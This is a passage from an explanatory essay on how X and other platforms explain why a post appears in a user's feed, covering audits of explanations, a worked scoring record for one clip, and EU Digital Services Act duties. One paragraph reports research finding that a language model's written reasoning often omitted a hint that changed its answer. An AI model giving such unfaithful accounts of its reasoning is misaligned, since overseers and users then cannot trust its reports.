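The file does not mention experiments either. It links to X's help page *About specific instances when a post’s reach may be limited*, where X says it is constantly running experiments "which may limit the reach of certain posts". If X limited the reach of an author's photo in an experiment, the author would not learn that from a file like the July one.

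Above all, the file covers only the author's own account and posts, so a viewer who downloads hers learns nothing about why a stranger's post reached her. Twitter's *Freedom of speech not reach* announced an earlier scheme in 2023, under which the company would publicly label tweets whose visibility it had limited and name the policy they might have broken. Those labels told a viewer why other people might not see a tweet, but they did not explain why she had seen it.

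### What viewers get

X's help page for viewers, *For You Home Timeline Recommendations*, describes a neural network that trains continuously on people's interactions. It lists signals "including, but not limited to" the accounts and topics the viewer follows, the posts she likes, and what people in her network like and follow. The page does not indicate which signals matter most, and it is the same for everyone. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* similarly describes a system that considers signals, makes predictions and ranks posts accordingly.

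Some platforms give reasons for showing individual posts. Facebook added a "Why am I seeing this post?" option to its feed in 2019, and TikTok introduced one for videos in 2022. Typical reasons are that the viewer follows the author, has commented on similar posts, or lives in a country where the video is popular.

Priyanjana Bengani, Jonathan Stray and Luke Thorburn list user-specific documentation separately from code, data and research in their menu of transparency options, which Narayanan cites in an article for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Facebook and TikTok give reasons for individual posts without publishing their ranking code, while X has mostly published code without giving reasons for individual posts.

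### Are the reasons true?

A notice is incomplete if it leaves out something that affected whether the post appeared, and unfaithful if it names something that had no effect.

The best-known test examined Facebook's explanations of advertisements. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers to install a browser extension that collected the ads they saw and Facebook's explanation for each. The researchers then bought ads aimed at these volunteers, so they could compare Facebook's explanations with the targeting they had chosen.

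Facebook's ad explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. They named at most one of the attributes an advertiser had targeted, and tended to pick one that many people shared. An advertiser could target people interested in a particular illness, add a very common attribute such as owning a smartphone, and expect the explanation to mention only the phone. Facebook has since changed its explanations, so these results are out of date, but any notice that gives only one of several reasons has the same weakness.

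Explanations of posts in a feed are harder to test, because outsiders don't choose the "targeting" and so don't know the right answer. Researchers who control everything an account does can still detect reasons that cannot be true, but they cannot confirm that a plausible reason is correct. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) controlled automated accounts to collect TikTok's explanations. They found that the explanations were largely generic and that some did not match what the account had done.

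Explanations written by a language model raise the same doubt. X's component for scoring replies stores the end of the model's reasoning, and X could one day show that text to the reply's author. But Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) added hints to test questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25 per cent of those cases. Newer models may do better, but a model's written explanation is still weak evidence of how it reached its answer.

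Users are unlikely to notice such failures. Bekavac and Mayer point out that researchers who study how people experience recommenders ask whether users understand why they got an item, not where the information in the explanation comes from. "Because you like football" might do very well in such a survey even if football had nothing to do with the recommendation.

### A record for one post

Checking a notice requires a fuller record of what happened. The record below is for a football clip from a stranger. Its coefficients and the usual out-of-network multiplier come from the August 2026 release, and all its other values are invented. For simplicity, it includes only six predictions and assumes the step that reduces repetition changed nothing.

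| Field | Value | Could X show it to the viewer? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 3 September, 20:14; place 31 of 35; scored afresh, not from stored candidates | Yes |
| Versions | Identifiers for the code, model and settings in use | Yes |
| How the system found the clip | Phoenix Retrieval, from her viewing history | Yes, unless it reveals what someone else did |
| Labels | Topic: football; no safety labels | Yes, here |
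| Predictions | Like 0.12; reply 0.010; copied link 0.002; viewing time 15 seconds; mute 0.0002; report 0.0001 | Yes, though many such records would help people copy the model |
| Coefficients | 0.5; 5; 20; 0.004 per second; −58.8; −234 | Already public |
| Adjustments | Out-of-network multiplier of 0.90 | Yes |
| Experiment group | Test of a weaker out-of-network reduction (usual multiplier: 0.75) | Yes, perhaps after the test ends |
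| Best post left out | A photo by an account she follows, score 0.140 | Only if she could see the photo anyway |
| Smallest changes that would have removed the clip | Two fewer football clips watched the day before, or the usual multiplier | Yes |

Multiplying each prediction by its coefficient and adding the results gives

0.060 + 0.050 + 0.040 + 0.060 − 0.012 − 0.023 = 0.175

The clip comes from an account she does not follow, so the system multiplies its score by 0.90, for a final score of 0.157. With the usual multiplier of 0.75, the final score would have been 0.131, below the photo's 0.140, and the photo would have taken the clip's place in the feed.

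The other change requires running the model again. Suppose she watched five football clips the day before. X could remove each clip from her history in turn, and then each pair. In this example, removing any single clip leaves the score above 0.140, but removing one particular pair lowers the predicted chance of a like to 0.09 and the viewing time to 13 seconds, which brings the score to 0.137.

Five clips need at most 15 extra runs, but a history of 500 actions contains 124,750 pairs. X would have to group similar actions or accept an approximate answer.

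"Smallest" is also ambiguous, because two watched videos and one setting can't be measured on a common scale. The record therefore gives the smallest change of each kind, one in the viewer's behaviour and one in X's choices. It leaves out changes such as blocking the clip's author, since blocking a post's author would have kept any other post out of her feed too.

Few people would want to read such a record for each post. A platform could shorten this one to "You're seeing this because you watch football", which is easy to read and true but leaves out the experiment.

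A short reason can be more complete than that. X could write: "You watched several football clips yesterday, and we are testing a feed with more posts from accounts you don't follow. Without either, you would have seen a photo from someone you follow." Mentioning the test would slightly embarrass X but add little reading time. Other posts may have ten causes that each mattered a little, and any short reason for those would leave some out. A link to the full record would let a viewer, or a researcher helping her, see what the notice omitted.

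### Other people in the record

Some fields could expose people other than the viewer. X's help page lists posts liked by people in the viewer's network as one of its signals, but in 2024 X made likes private, so that only a post's author can see who liked it. A record showing that the system found a clip because Ana had liked it would reveal her like to the viewer. Even "someone you follow liked this" would identify Ana to a viewer who follows only a few accounts.

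Telling the viewer why the photo lost its place can also be a problem. In the example, the photo lost because its score was too low, and the viewer can still find it on the profile of someone she follows. But if it had lost because of a spam label, the record would reveal a judgement about its author that might well be wrong. X should tell the author about that label and tell the viewer only that a rule removed a competing post.

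X could explain why a post appeared without permanently keeping a full record of every post. The August system already keeps scored candidates for three minutes. If a viewer pressed a "why this post?" button within that time, X could save the relevant entries, along with her history, the settings and the model version. It could work out the answer later, and only for posts that somebody had asked about.

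### What European law requires

Several duties in the European Union's Digital Services Act bear on what users are told. Bekavac and Mayer discuss most of them, and Onyx Digital Intelligence adds Article 17.

| Article | Who gets the information | What they get | Does it explain a single post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Everyone | The recommender's main parameters, in plain language | No |
| 38 | Users of very large platforms | At least one feed option that does not use profiling | No |
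| 40(3) | Regulators | An explanation of the recommender's design and logic | Possibly, if they ask |
| 40(4) | Vetted researchers | Non-public data needed to study systemic risks | Possibly, under access controls |
| 17 | The author of a restricted post | Specific reasons for the restriction | Yes, but to the author |
| 26 | Anyone who sees an advertisement | The main parameters used to choose who sees it | Yes, but only for advertisements |

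Article 27 comes closest to giving users an explanation. Its second paragraph requires the main parameters to "explain why certain information is suggested" to the user, and to include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. But the first paragraph requires platforms to put the parameters in their terms and conditions, which are the same for everybody, so the parameters can only describe the system in general. Article 27 therefore doesn't give users a right to an explanation of each post, though its second paragraph could be read that way.

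Article 26 supports this reading. It requires platforms to give each viewer the main parameters for each advertisement in real time. The legislators therefore knew how to require explanations of single items, and they did so for advertisements but not for ordinary posts.

X's help page may not satisfy even the general duty, because it lists signals without explaining their relative importance. Bekavac and Mayer add that X's undisclosed method of selecting "evergreen" posts would plausibly count as a main parameter if the feed uses it. X meets Article 38 with its chronological Following feed.

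Authors have stronger rights. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post for breaking the law or its own rules must give the author a clear and specific statement of reasons. Restrictions include demotion and shadow banning, according to the act's introductory text. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against X in a case brought by Danny Mekić, a Dutch user whose account X had made harder to find without properly telling him why. A monthly file that gives only totals would hardly count as a specific statement of reasons. But Article 17 does not cover posts that rank low because the model predicts few likes, or deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which includes much spam.

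Onyx Digital Intelligence found that the act does not require X to publish its classifier prompts, but also has no exemption for information that could help people game the system. Article 15 does require platforms to report indicators of the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. The August code counts how often the system skips a label because the author has a high reputation or a grey badge. Onyx found no published figure for this, although X evidently collects it.

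Under data protection law, viewers can also request the personal data that X holds about them, which may include inferred interests. But X has a month to reply, and by then it may have deleted the predictions for any particular post. The law also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of some automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice held that a complex formula or a description of every step would not satisfy this right. It suggested telling the person how much different data about her would have changed the result, much like the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. However, the right covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and the choice of one post in a feed would rarely qualify.

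No provision therefore seems to entitle viewers to a reason for each ordinary post. People outside the EU often have even fewer rights. Onyx, which focuses on South African users, found no local equivalent of Articles 17, 27 or 40, and says a visibility label would almost certainly not meet the threshold in the country's law on automated decisions.

### The fine and the open inquiry

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. Besides the blue checkmark, the decision covered shortcomings in X's public ad repository and obstacles to researchers' access to public data. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply with the rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

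The Commission is examining the recommender in a separate proceeding, which it opened in December 2023 and extended on 26 January 2026 to cover how X manages the recommender's risks. In January 2025, the Commission also ordered X to keep internal documents about changes to its algorithms until the end of that year.

As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have announced a finding on X's recommender. In November, however, it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's recommender has a harmful "rabbit hole effect" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). TikTok can contest that finding before the Commission decides.

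The Commission is also investigating Grok, which X users prompted to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks what regulators can achieve against more contested harms if they cannot enforce the law in a case like this. Harms attributed to a ranking system are contested because it is difficult to show that the system, and not the users, caused them.

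Records like the one for the football clip would help with that. Bekavac and Mayer note that American and European law both shield platforms from liability for what users post, but not for the platforms' own design decisions. A sample of records could show whether harmful posts reached people because of their own habits or because of a setting X chose. Regulators therefore have a reason to ask for such records, and X may be wary of keeping them for the same reason. But the inquiry concerns how X manages risks across the whole service, so even after a decision against X, viewers might not learn why they were shown a particular post.
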